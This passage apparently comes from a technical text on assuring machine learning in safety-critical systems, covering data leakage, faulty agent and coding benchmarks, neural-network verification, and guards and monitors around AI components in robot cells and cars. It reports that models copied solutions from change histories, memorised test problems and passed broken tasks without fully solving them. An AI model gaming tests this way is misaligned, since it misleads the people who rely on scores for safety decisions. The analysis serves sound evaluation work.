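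Correcting one source of data leakage can leave another in place. *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (2026) found overlapping pieces of the same recordings in both its training and test sets, and switched to testing on a motor load absent from training. In the CWRU data, however, the other loads still come from the same bearings, so the problem that Vieira and colleagues describe remains. *When Labels Are Scarce* (2026) is more careful, and presents its CWRU results as a test of changed operating conditions, not of independent bearings. Overlapping pieces alone can greatly inflate accuracy. In maintenance data on engines, bearings and hydraulics, *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues, 2026) found that careless splitting could raise accuracy from a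 genuine 20–60% to 99.9%.

A test on bearings from the training data would be valid for the claim that a model recognises the damage in those bearings at another load. That claim is of little use to a plant, because staff replace a bearing once they know it is damaged. Vieira and colleagues therefore recommend splitting the data to match the intended use. A monitor that will run on new machines needs to be tested on machines whose data were not used to train it.

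### Airline tasks with the wrong answers

A test can also be invalid because its scoring is wrong. The study of AI agents in the previous section used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues report that *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had found errors in the other 24. An agent that solved all 26 sound tasks but got no credit for the rest would have scored 52% on the full set.

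Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists the kinds of error found in the tasks and answer keys. Some answer keys contained wrong passenger details. Some tasks were ambiguous, or impossible because they referred to dates in the past. Other answer keys contradicted the airline's own policy, for example by expecting the agent to cancel a flight when the policy forbade it. This is the most worrying kind for safety, because an agent can pass such a task only by breaking the policy. In the chemical plant, the equivalent would be an answer key that expects the technician to open a line without draining it.

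Rabanser and colleagues compared results with and without the faulty tasks. Removing these tasks raised accuracy considerably for all the agents and also improved calibration. An agent that solves a task and reports high confidence looks overconfident if a faulty answer key marks it wrong. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. That makes sense for consistency, since an agent marked wrong on every run counts as perfectly consistent. Results from the full set would therefore have understated the agents' accuracy and exaggerated their overconfidence.

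A successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), restructured the task descriptions and had reviewers run each task in simulation and refine the instructions. Errors remained, and *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) gives the example of a customer who cancels two reservations and asks what the other flights cost. The agent correctly added $402 and $306 to get $708, but the answer key required $1,628, which included the cancelled reservations.

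Errors in the tests can also help an agent. *Veritas* (2026) identifies 24 airline tasks in the successor whose correct solution changes nothing in the database. An agent that does nothing gets the same result on these tasks as one that handles the request properly. The maintainers released further corrected task sets in March 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *τ-bench*.

### OpenAI's audits of coding tests

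Two widely used tests of programming ability had problems with both scoring and leakage. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from real open-source projects. In each task, a model gets a description of a fault and changes the program, which must then pass tests that the model cannot see. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

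OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, or about 82. Some tests required a particular function name that the problem description did not mention, so correct programs failed. Others checked for features that the description did not specify.

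The 82 flawed problems make up about 16% of the full set. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%, only slightly above the best score at the time. Flaws in the test may therefore explain much of what looked like a limit of the models.

The high scores were doubtful too. The audit found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce details of some problems or their published solutions from memory. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the test a model had seen in training. It stopped reporting the scores and recommended another test, SWE-Bench Pro.

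Later in 2026 OpenAI withdrew that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public tasks), while software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, the best model must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the test.

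Some tests failed to catch incomplete solutions, so a model could pass a broken task without fully solving it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* also reports that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

OpenAI uses such results in safety decisions and warns that flawed tests can misrepresent safety cases. If a plant wants to know whether an assistant is good enough, a score that is too high is dangerous. But an overly strict test can also be dangerous when a developer wants to show that a model is too weak to do some kind of harm, because it can score the model too low.

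### From a good score to a safety claim

The argument that good test results justify a safety claim has five premises, and the cases above break four of them.

1. A system that meets the requirement is acceptably safe. This fails in the robot cell if the requirement covers the stop but not the restart.
2. The scoring is right. This fails for the airline tasks with wrong answer keys and for the coding tests that reject correct programs.
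3. The test cases are as new to the system as the cases it will meet in use. This fails when the test bearings also appear in the training data, or when a model has seen the solutions to a coding problem.
4. The test cases cover the conditions of use, in proportions that match the operational profile or that engineers can correct for. This fails when no test image shows a kneeling worker, or when the cell moves to a factory with a dark floor.
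5. The system and its surroundings stay as they were during the test. A later section deals with this premise.

A higher score does not make any of these premises true, and neither do more test cases of the same kind. A score of 100% on familiar bearings is no better evidence about new bearings than a score of 95%, and the higher-scoring model may simply have memorised more. If the factory took 20,000 images of upright workers instead of 2,000, the statistical uncertainty would shrink, but the engineers would know no more about kneeling workers.

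### Trials on site and checked simulation

Supporters of testing can reply that these are faults of particular tests, and that engineers can make tests reflect actual use. Engineers can test the system at the site where it will operate and simulate cases that are too rare or dangerous to stage, after checking the simulation against data from the site. This reply largely succeeds for common conditions.

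Suppose the factory runs the camera network for four weeks without letting it control the arm. A light curtain, a row of beams across the entrance, stops the arm instead, and a person has to restart it. Staff check the video to see when the network would have restarted the arm too early. At one entry an hour, the trial covers 672 entries. With the figures above, the network would miss a kneeling worker in 0.8% of them, so the chance that the trial reveals the problem is

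1 − 0.992⁶⁷² ≈ 99.5%

A condition that occurs in only one entry in 5,000 has just a 13% chance of appearing in the trial at all.

Trials for the bearing monitor have a similar limit because damage is rare. If 1% of a plant's 500 bearings become damaged each year, a one-year trial would include about five damaged bearings. A monitor that detects only 55% of damaged bearings would still have about a 5% chance of finding all five, so a year without a miss is weak evidence of a high detection rate.

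A trial can also check the requirement itself, but only if staff record more than the requirement mentions. If they compared only stopping times with the 0.5-second limit, their results would not show the early restarts.

The engineers could use simulation to supply the rare cases, generating thousands of images of people kneeling, crawling or carrying panels. To check the simulation, they could photograph 200 kneeling workers and simulate the same scenes. If the network misses 20 of the real workers but only four of the simulated ones, the simulated images are too easy, and the simulated results for other postures are probably too optimistic as well. Equal totals would not validate the simulation if the network missed different people in the two sets, because the agreement could be a coincidence.

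Checking simulated results against real ones requires real data, which are missing in the cases where simulation is most useful. Agreement on kneeling workers gives some reason to trust the results for simulated crawling workers, but much less for simulated smoke or a cracked lens. The simulation also contains only what its developers thought to include. If nobody thinks of a worker lying under the conveyor to free a jammed casting, she will be missing from the simulation, as she was from the test images.

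## Verifiability and the need for a specification

Trials and simulations cover only the cases that occur or that someone thinks of. A mathematical proof can cover every case in a given range, including those nobody has imagined, but engineers can prove that a system meets a requirement only if they can state the requirement exactly. Verifiability therefore depends on specifiability, which is how correctly and completely a list of requirements can describe the system. Delseny and colleagues count both among the main challenges of certifying machine learning. The camera network's lack of a specification is a more basic problem than the difficulty of verifying it.

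### Defining a person

Any factory worker understands the requirement "stop if a person is present", but to check the camera network against it, engineers need a rule that decides for every possible image whether it shows a person. There are about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible greyscale images of just 100 by 100 pixels with 256 levels of brightness. The rule would have to settle whether a gloved hand at the edge of the picture or a reflection in a steel door counts as a person. Nobody can write such a rule in terms of pixels. If someone could, developers would be able to program it directly instead of training a network.

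Certification usually expects a correct and complete specification before a system enters service. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, explain that this is hard to provide for a system that works in an "open context", an environment too varied for anyone to define the right behaviour in every situation. This leaves a gap between what people intend and what they specify. They attribute the gap to the task rather than to machine learning, since a programmer who wrote rules by hand for recognising people would also lack a complete specification.

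Replacing the network with ordinary code would therefore not solve the problem, but changing the task might. Engineers can specify and check a requirement such as "stop if anything interrupts a beam of the light curtain", although the arm will then also stop for an empty trolley.

### Intent, correctness and innocuity

Bloomfield and Rushby call their three verification tasks intent, correctness and innocuity. Each fails for the camera network in a different way.

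Intent concerns whether the specification matches the requirements. There is hardly anything to examine here because, as Bloomfield and Rushby observe, components based on machine learning typically have no specification. If engineers treated the labelled images as one, they would have to show that the images cover everyone who might enter the cell, and the case of the kneeling worker has already shown that they do not.

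An implementation is correct if it matches its specification. If the labelled images are the specification, correctness is easy to check, and the network fails because it makes ten errors on the test images. Its 99.5% accuracy is a statistical observation, not a demonstration of correctness. Bloomfield and Rushby see no strong grounds other than such observations for accepting either the intent or the correctness of a learned component.

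Innocuity concerns the parts of an implementation that no requirement specifies. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a program that needs only trigonometric functions but includes a whole mathematical library. Engineers can remove the unused functions or show that nothing calls them. A network has no such separate parts, so if it has learned to associate people with their shadows, engineers can neither remove that association nor show that it is harmless.

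### Code coverage and its substitutes

Engineers check how thoroughly they have tested conventional software by measuring code coverage. The simplest measure is the share of a program's statements that ran at least once during testing. Stricter measures depend on whether the tests took both branches of every decision. If the program that drives the robot arm has five lines for handling a jammed gripper and none of them ran, either a test is missing or the lines serve no requirement and should perhaps be removed. Code coverage is useful because a conventional program handles different situations with different lines.

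A neural network runs the same lines of code whatever the image shows, multiplying, adding and applying a few simple functions. A single image of an empty cell may therefore give 100% statement coverage, even though the network relies on its learned weights to distinguish a kneeling worker from a standing one.

Researchers have instead proposed counting the neurons that tests activate. An artificial neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and, in many networks, outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A neuron is active if its output is above zero or some other threshold, and neuron coverage is the share of neurons that were active in at least one test. Stricter versions measure the range of values each neuron took, or combinations of active neurons.

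Neural coverage measures can show that two tests exercise a network differently, but they do not connect to requirements. Engineers cannot tell from an inactive neuron which situation they forgot to test, and 2,000 images of upright workers might activate every neuron without testing any other posture. Measuring coverage by combinations of neurons soon becomes impractical, because 300 neurons that can each be on or off have about 10⁹⁰ possible patterns. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) consider neural coverage, accuracy and variety of inputs to be limited evidence about the safety of a whole system.

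One proposal is to base tests and coverage on an explicit model of the scene, with its objects and the relations between them. For a robot cell, engineers could list six postures, five kinds of load, four kinds of lighting and ten positions, which makes 1,200 combinations. Each untested combination describes a specific situation that engineers can stage, such as a kneeling worker in low sun. But coverage measures only the listed combinations, which may omit situations such as a worker lying under the conveyor.

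### A proof for a network with two inputs

Formal verification of a network means proving that its output has a stated property for every input in a stated set. A very small network is enough to show how this works. Suppose it receives two sensor readings, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and computes

*h*₁ = max(0, 2*x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁)

*y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂

The arm stops if *y* is above 0.3. The specification requires a stop whenever *x*₁ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and *x*₂ is between 0.1 and 0.3. The proof works through the network one step at a time and finds the lowest and highest value each quantity can have:

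1. 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ is lowest when *x*₁ is low and *x*₂ is high, which gives 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Its highest value is 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. Both are positive, so *h*₁ lies in [0.5, 1.1].
2. *x*₂ − *x*₁ lies between 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5 and 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. It is always negative, so *h*₂ is always 0.
3. *y* therefore lies in [0.5, 1.1] and is always above 0.3.

This shows that the stop occurs for infinitely many pairs of readings, which no number of tests could show. The lowest possible value is also 0.2 above the threshold, and rounding errors in such a short calculation would be far smaller than that.

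The proof does not show that people always produce readings in that range. If someone in dark overalls produces *x*₁ = 0.2 and *x*₂ = 0.5, then *h*₁ is 0, *h*₂ is 0.3 and *y* is −0.3. The arm keeps moving, and the proof is still valid. An empty cell might also produce readings inside the range, and the arm would then stop unnecessarily. The calculation shows that the system meets one specification, but not that the specification captures what its designers intended.

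### When the bounds are too loose

Interval calculations can also fail to prove things that are true. Suppose the second neuron computes *h*₃ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) instead, and *y* is *h*₁ − *h*₃. For the same readings, *h*₃ lies in [0.1, 0.5], so the calculation puts *y* between 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and 1.1 − 0.1 = 1.0. This does not show that the arm always stops. Yet both neurons are positive throughout the range, so

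*y* = (2*x*₁ − *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = *x*₁

which is never below 0.4. The intervals are too wide because they combine the lowest *h*₁ with the highest *h*₃. The first occurs only when *x*₂ is 0.3 and the second only when it is 0.1.

One remedy is to divide the range into smaller boxes. Cutting each input's range into five equal parts gives 25 boxes, and in each the interval calculation puts *y* at 0.32 or more, which completes the proof. This is practical for two inputs, but a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and cutting each range into five would give 5³⁰⁷² boxes.

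The other remedy is to track formulas instead of intervals, which here gives *y* = *x*₁ at once. This gets harder when a neuron is zero for some inputs in the range and positive for others. The verification tool must then either enclose the neuron's output between straight lines, which makes the result less precise, or treat the two cases separately, which can double the work with each such neuron. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best-performing tools combine linear bounds with case splitting and run on graphics processors.

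### Properties of physical quantities

Reluplex, an early tool that Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, became known for its use on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. Its five inputs describe the aircraft's state in physical quantities such as distance and speed, so engineers could write down ten properties that the advice should have.

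Checking one property originally took from seconds to days, and some checks never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. Faster computers account for some of the improvement, but the methods have clearly advanced too.

Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, contributed a more industrial case, in which networks estimate the remaining useful life of a component from sensor readings. Some of the required properties set a range for the estimate when the readings are in certain ranges. Others require the estimate to move in the right direction when the readings change. A plant could require the same of a bearing monitor, for example that stronger vibration never lengthens the predicted life. This rule excludes one kind of absurd answer, though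 it does not define the right answer for any bearing. Seven tools settled all 62 of the Collins properties, proving 45 and refuting 17.

Control tasks are also easier to specify than recognition. Rueß and Burton express the safety of emergency braking as EB(*S*) ⊆ *S*. This means that if a car is in a set *S* of situations that engineers know to be safe, braking must keep it in *S*. The competition had a similar requirement for networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters that certify the safety of a controller. Three tools reached a verdict on all 12 cases, and half of the networks did not meet the requirement.

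### Proofs about images

No one can write down the set of all pictures of a person, so engineers verify a smaller claim called local robustness. They take one correctly classified image and try to prove that its classification stays the same if each pixel changes by no more than a small amount, often one step on the 255-step brightness scale. For a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, a limit of one step covers up to 3³⁰⁷² images, a number with more than 1,400 digits.

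The altered images all look the same to a person. If the original shows an upright worker, so do the others, and the proof of robustness does not cover the same worker kneeling. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that engineers ultimately want accuracy from a recognition system, not robustness.

The table shows how the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, performed on several sets of networks. A property counts as refuted if the tool finds an input that violates it, and as unsettled if the tool runs out of time.

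| Task of the networks | Parameters | Properties | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn advice for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft components | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Image classification, small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
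| Image classification, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classification (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Across the main part of the competition, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 properties, or 94%. It proved only 59% of all the properties and refuted another 35%. A refutation is useful to developers, but it shows that the network lacks the property, so it can't support a safety claim.

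Difficulty does not depend only on the number of parameters. The transformers, which use the attention operation found in language models, are tiny, but their arithmetic is harder to enclose between straight lines. VGGNet-16 has only 18 properties, which range from a change to one pixel to a change to every pixel. The shares also depend on how people chose the properties. For some image sets, the proposers removed cases that a simple method could already prove, which makes the results look worse than they would on ordinary images. The developers of α,β-CROWN proposed several of the sets.

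Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One set in the competition uses classifiers trained this way to sort images into ten classes. For changes of up to two brightness steps, one of these networks classified 84% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the answer robust for 66%. For changes of up to eight steps, a network of the same design was provably robust on 35% of the images but correct on only 57%, which is too inaccurate for a robot cell even with the proofs.

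### Errors in the verification tools

Verification tools may themselves have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one wrong result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One of them did so 955 times, largely because of a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

Wrong proofs are harder to detect than wrong counterexamples. The organisers can check a reported counterexample by running the network on it, but they can usually check a reported proof only by comparing it with other tools' results. On the small transformers, one tool reported proofs of all 200 properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. This could be a real advance or a bug. The proposers had removed most of the images with known counterexamples, and they warn that this set may not reveal unsound tools. Two other sets provide a partial check because they contain problems whose answers the proposers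 know in advance. The organisers eventually want tools to produce proofs that others can check.

Rounding is a further difficulty, because many tools assume exact numbers but the installed network rounds them. Ladner and colleagues fixed the software version used to check counterexamples, but acknowledge that borderline cases may still come out differently elsewhere. For the robot cell, a proof that holds only by a tiny margin would need to be rechecked on the computer that runs the network.

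### Compared with networks in use

Bloomfield and Rushby say typical networks have millions or even billions of parameters. If the camera network has three million, it is no larger than some that the tools can handle, but its pictures are probably much larger. The image sets whose networks have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters use pictures of at most 64 by 64 pixels, while an industrial camera may deliver a million pixels or more. To include an object detector in the competition, its proposers replaced the main part with a much smaller network and reduced the pictures to 52 by 52 pixels. Even then, α,β-CROWN proved only that at least one box around the object survives small changes to the picture, and it proved this in 66 of 72 cases.

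Language models are far beyond what formal verification tools can handle. The Qwen model that gave 80 different answers about Feynman has 235 billion parameters, about 1,700 times as many as VGGNet-16. Zheng and colleagues say that formal verification of such models faces severe problems of scale and specification. Faster tools may help with scale, but the chemical plant would still need to define a correct repair instruction for every question a technician might ask.

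The competition includes one attempt to verify a small sentence classifier. Researchers took questions that people might ask a chatbot, such as requests for medical advice, and reworded each one in many ways without changing its meaning. A language model turned each version into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers then found the smallest box containing all the versions of each question, and the tools had to prove that the classifier labels every point in the box as the right kind of question. The best tools settled all 1,080 cases, proving only 418 and refuting 662.

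The plant could use such a classifier to recognise questions about pressurised lines and send them to a supervisor. The proof would cover a network of about 4,000 parameters, but not the language model that produces the numbers. A technician's wording could also fall outside the box. Some points inside the box may not correspond to any sentence, so some of the refutations may be harmless.

### Explanations as evidence

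Proofs cover so little of what engineers want to know that some hope explanations of a model's output can help with the rest. One common kind is a heat map, which marks the parts of a picture that most influenced the answer. Another is a counterfactual, which describes a change to the input that would have changed the answer. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a refused loan that the system would have approved if the applicant had earned $5,000 more.

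Explanations belong in a safety case because they can show what an answer depends on, which test scores and proofs of local robustness do not. Suppose the heat maps for the camera network keep highlighting the yellow line on the floor and not the people. The network may have learned to react when feet cover the line. It would then score well on images of people standing on the line but miss anyone who has stepped past it. An engineer who sees the maps can suspect this before anyone gets hurt. The problem is also relevant to innocuity, since the network is doing something that no requirement specifies.

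But an explanation usually applies to only one set of input values. In the first small network above, with *x*₁ = 0.5 and *x*₂ = 0.2, a correct counterfactual is that the arm would not have stopped if *x*₁ had been 0.25. When *x*₂ = 0.3, however, the limit for *x*₁ is 0.3. An engineer can work out the whole pattern for two input variables, but a thousand heat maps of a large network are still separate observations, with the same gaps in coverage as the images they come from.

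An explanation can also misrepresent the model. A heat map simplifies a calculation with millions of steps, and people tend to accept a map that highlights what they would have looked at themselves. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that counterfactual explanations can be manipulated. When a language model explains its own answer, the explanation is also generated text, and nothing guarantees that it describes how the model produced the answer.

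Bloomfield and Rushby argue that, in some applications, an output and its explanation may be acceptable, however the system produced them, if they pass an independent check. Suppose a draft from the maintenance assistant omits the step to drain the line on the grounds that the line is already empty. A technician can read the pressure gauge. If it shows zero, the omission is justified, even if the model arrived at it by chance. The gauge reading is evidence for that one draft, not for the model.

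There is no such gauge for the camera network, so an explanation can expose a fault but can't show that there are none. Engineers can still use the heat maps to decide what to test next. For example, they could cover the yellow line with cardboard and walk through the cell again.

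## Whether the AI component or the whole system must have these properties

Tests, proofs and explanations cannot yet show that the camera network will recognise everyone who enters the robot cell. Engineers can keep improving that evidence, or they can arrange the rest of the cell so that safety depends less on the network.

### The dependability and trustworthiness views

Bloomfield and Rushby describe two views of the problem. In the dependability view, engineers trust the AI component as little as possible. They surround it with guards, which are simpler components that check or limit what it can cause to happen, and assure the guards by conventional methods. A pure dependability case would take no credit for anything the AI component does well. In the trustworthiness view, engineers seek assurance of the AI component itself through the way they train, analyse and test it, and a pure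 trustworthiness case would take full credit for what the component does well.

Bloomfield and Rushby lean towards dependability. They welcome research on the other approach but do not consider it feasible in most current applications. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) also starts from the position that deep learning cannot be trusted with safety-critical decisions. Michael Bearman states his view in the title of a trade-press article, *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (EHS Today, 2026).

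Dong and colleagues' work on estimating how often a classifier errs is nearer the trustworthiness end, as are most of the properties that Delseny and colleagues list for machine learning. Nvidia, which sells computing systems for robots, wants developers to consider safety in every layer, from the processor to the sensor data. According to Hannover Messe's *Safety Becomes the Key to the Physical AI Era*, the company objects to adding safety as a protective layer only at the end of a project. This vendor's position is compatible with guards that designers plan from the start.

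Most practice falls between relying entirely on the AI component and relying entirely on a guard, because testing supports only modest claims about the component, and many tasks have no adequate guard that works without AI. Even with a good guard, the AI component has to work well enough that the guard rarely needs to act.

### A guard for the robot cell

Suppose the factory rebuilds the cell. A trained model now plans the arm's movements, so the arm can pick up castings lying at odd angles and steer around people. The guard consists of a certified laser scanner at floor level, a speed limiter and a safety controller, none of which contains a trained model.

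1. The model chooses the next movement and sends it to the arm.
2. The scanner measures distances across the floor many times a second, and the controller checks whether anything is inside an outer or an inner zone.
3. If something is in the outer zone, the speed limiter keeps the arm below a fixed speed, whatever the model requests.
4. If something is in the inner zone, or the scanner stops reporting, the controller cuts the power and springs close the brakes.
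5. The arm stays at rest until someone presses a reset button outside the cell.

The model cannot delay or cancel a stop. The guard is also much easier to assure than the model, because the controller only compares distances with fixed limits and needs no definition of a person. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, recommend guards for tasks where checking a result is simpler than producing it.

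The guard must be independent of the AI component. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) explains what this means under IEC 61508. Engineers analyse which failures could affect both parts or spread from one to the other, and remove the causes. They can then treat the AI component as not safety-related, and the guard must meet the safety integrity level that the AI component would have needed.

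Conventional parts can meet demanding targets. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, cite an emergency-stop design from Siemens, their employer. The stop button, the controller and the two switches that cut the power have a combined rate of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or one in about 136 million hours. These calculations cover failures of the parts, so they would not include a working scanner missing a person because its window is dusty.

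### Fraunhofer's safety envelope for Hitachi

*Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes an industrial design of this general type that the institute developed for Hitachi. In a simulated cell, a robot arm moves a workpiece to a goal while a worker enters the workspace in various ways. A model trained by trial and error in simulation plans the arm's path. This training gives no guarantee about the paths the model will produce.

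The researchers began with a list of generic AI risk factors, worked out how each could affect this system, and chose measures to reduce the risk during operation. They group the measures as self-protecting, self-monitoring and self-checking, which together form an "AI Safety Envelope" around the model. The model still determines how to reach the goal, the part that is hard to program by hand, but the envelope can intervene.

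Fraunhofer IKS ran 10,000 simulated scenarios and recorded how many ended safely and how many ended with the workpiece at its goal. Each measure made the system safer, and all of them together did better than any one alone. In some scenarios the envelope intervened even though the model would have finished safely by itself. The institute considers the lost productivity acceptable.

The project description gives neither rate, so readers cannot judge the size of the improvement. Even 10,000 safe scenarios out of 10,000 would only support a claim that the failure rate is at most about one in 3,300, and only for the simulated worker. Kreutz, Beck and colleagues (2026) say in the project's research paper, *Architectural Mitigation of Control AI Risk Factors for Safe Human-Robot-Collaboration*, that there is little other work on safety architectures for AI that controls machines.

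### Combining two layers

In the rebuilt cell, the arm can hit someone only if the model and the guard both miss her. Suppose the model misses one person in 100 and the guard misses one in 1,000. If they fail independently, both miss the same person with a probability of

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. Now suppose that a tenth of the guard's misses happen when dust fills the cell, and that this dust always blinds the model's camera too. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one cause defeats several layers at once. For the other nine-tenths of the guard's misses, the model still has its usual chance of one in 100 of missing the person. The result is

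0.001 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.000109

or about one in 9,000, which is eleven times worse.

Dust accounts for more than 90% of that figure. A much better model, which missed one person in 1,000 in clean air, would improve the figure only to about one in 9,900. An extractor fan that halved the guard's dust-related misses would improve it to about one in 17,000.

The guard misses one person in 1,000 overall, but about one in 92 of the people the model has already missed. Those people depend on the guard, so testing it with ordinary entries greatly understates how often it fails when it is needed.

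Ding and colleagues report a common-cause factor of 10%, which they call conservative, for the two redundant channels in the Siemens design. A tenth is therefore a realistic share of failures to consider as common to both channels. But that factor is for conventional hardware, and there is no comparable standard figure for a scanner and a trained model.

Testing the model and the guard separately is not enough to support the combined figure of one in 100,000. By the rule given earlier, it takes about 300 entries without a miss to support the model's figure and 3,000 to support the guard's, but multiplying the two figures assumes that the layers fail independently. Bloomfield and Rushby call this multiplication naive because there is no feasible way to validate that assumption. Supporting the combined figure directly would take 300,000 entries without a miss.

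### Guards that need AI themselves

The scanner is a suitable guard because it is acceptable for the cell to stop for any object. If driverless trolleys started bringing castings into the cell every ten minutes, the scanner would stop the arm six times an hour, and the factory would want a guard that ignores trolleys but stops for people. Such a guard would probably need a trained model, with all the problems of the original camera network.

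This is the main objection to the dependability view, and Bloomfield and Rushby take it seriously. They call a system "assuredly guarded" if it has conventional, non-AI guards, and "unassuredly guarded" if its guards depend on AI. An unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace can be assuredly guarded, because ordinary navigation equipment can check its position. A self-driving car is much harder to guard. Conventional software can check each planned manoeuvre against the car's model of its surroundings, but it won't detect a danger to a pedestrian whom the perception system has left out of that model.

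*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that soldered cables to 108 electric motors in about five hours at a factory in South Korea, without a fence. Its guard used a neural network to predict from laser measurements which parts of the surrounding space were occupied. The robot slowed to 70% of its normal speed if something was in the outer zone and stopped if something was in the inner one. The researchers call the guard a prototype and do not claim that it is certified. Five hours is also far too short to establish a low rate of dangerous failures.

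One way to meet the objection is to use different kinds of sensor. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues that their errors are approximately independent. Bad weather affects cameras but hardly affects radar, while stray metal objects cause errors in radar but not in cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar (laser scanning), but cameras tend to miss objects in it, whereas lidar tends to report objects that are not there.

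Later work gives reasons for caution about relying on redundancy. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that radar and lidar software can both have trouble separating stationary objects from the background, so both may miss the same object. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes faults that arise between the sensors and the software that combines their data, such as frozen images or a calibration error that shifts positions while each sensor appears to work normally. Preliminary results in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) suggest that neural networks can make correlated errors even with different data sources, though the study did not test sensors as different as cameras and radar.

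Combining the sensors can also introduce new failures. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. The car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and something unknown, and never determined where she was heading. Developers now use better methods, but according to Bloomfield and Rushby nobody knows how to assure them.

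Engineers can also narrow the operating conditions until a conventional guard is enough. The factory could build a hatch for the trolleys, with a switch that makes the controller ignore that part of the floor while a trolley is docked. The guard then needs no AI, but it will not detect a worker who follows a trolley through the hatch. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly propose giving cars several conventional guards, each for a narrow set of conditions, such as slow traffic or a motorway. The car must then reliably detect which conditions apply, and they think this detection may be simple enough to assure.

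A third possibility is to use several layers. Nuclear plants have a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that intervenes early, and a shutdown system that provides the safety guarantee. In a car, an AI-based safety system could act as the limitation system, changing lanes early to avoid an obstacle, with conventional emergency braking as the last layer. The table shows how Bloomfield and Rushby judge the main combinations.

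| Design | Can engineers assure the whole system? |
|---|---|
| AI alone | No |
| AI with a conventional backup guard | Yes, if the guard covers the hazards and its crude interventions are acceptable |
| AI with a guard that relies on the AI's model of the surroundings | No, because an error in that model misleads both |
| AI with a guard that has its own AI-built model of the surroundings | No, because the guard's model may be the wrong one |
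| Several different perception systems that build one shared model, with a guard for actions | Weakly |
| The same, with a conventional backup guard | Yes, and the backup should have to act less often |

In the last design, the AI layers make the backup's abrupt interventions rarer, but the strong safety claim still depends on the backup, which must therefore cover every serious hazard by itself. Emergency braking in cars does not do this. In tests that Bloomfield and Rushby cite, current systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions.

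### The cost of false stops

An AI-based guard can also stop the arm for no reason. If it checks ten images a second and wrongly reports a person in one image in 100,000, it causes a false stop about every 2.8 hours. Each false stop interrupts production, and staff who reset the arm several times a day may start to do so without looking.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes measuring how much safety a monitor adds, how much hazard remains, and how much availability is lost. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies these measures to a system that helps aircraft land using a camera. Without monitors, the remaining hazard scored 0.202. Two monitors, one for the operating conditions and one for unfamiliar images, reduced it to 0.127, with an availability loss of 0.275. The monitor for unfamiliar images rejected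 many foggy or noisy images that the landing system would have handled correctly, because it did not account for how well the system can handle them.

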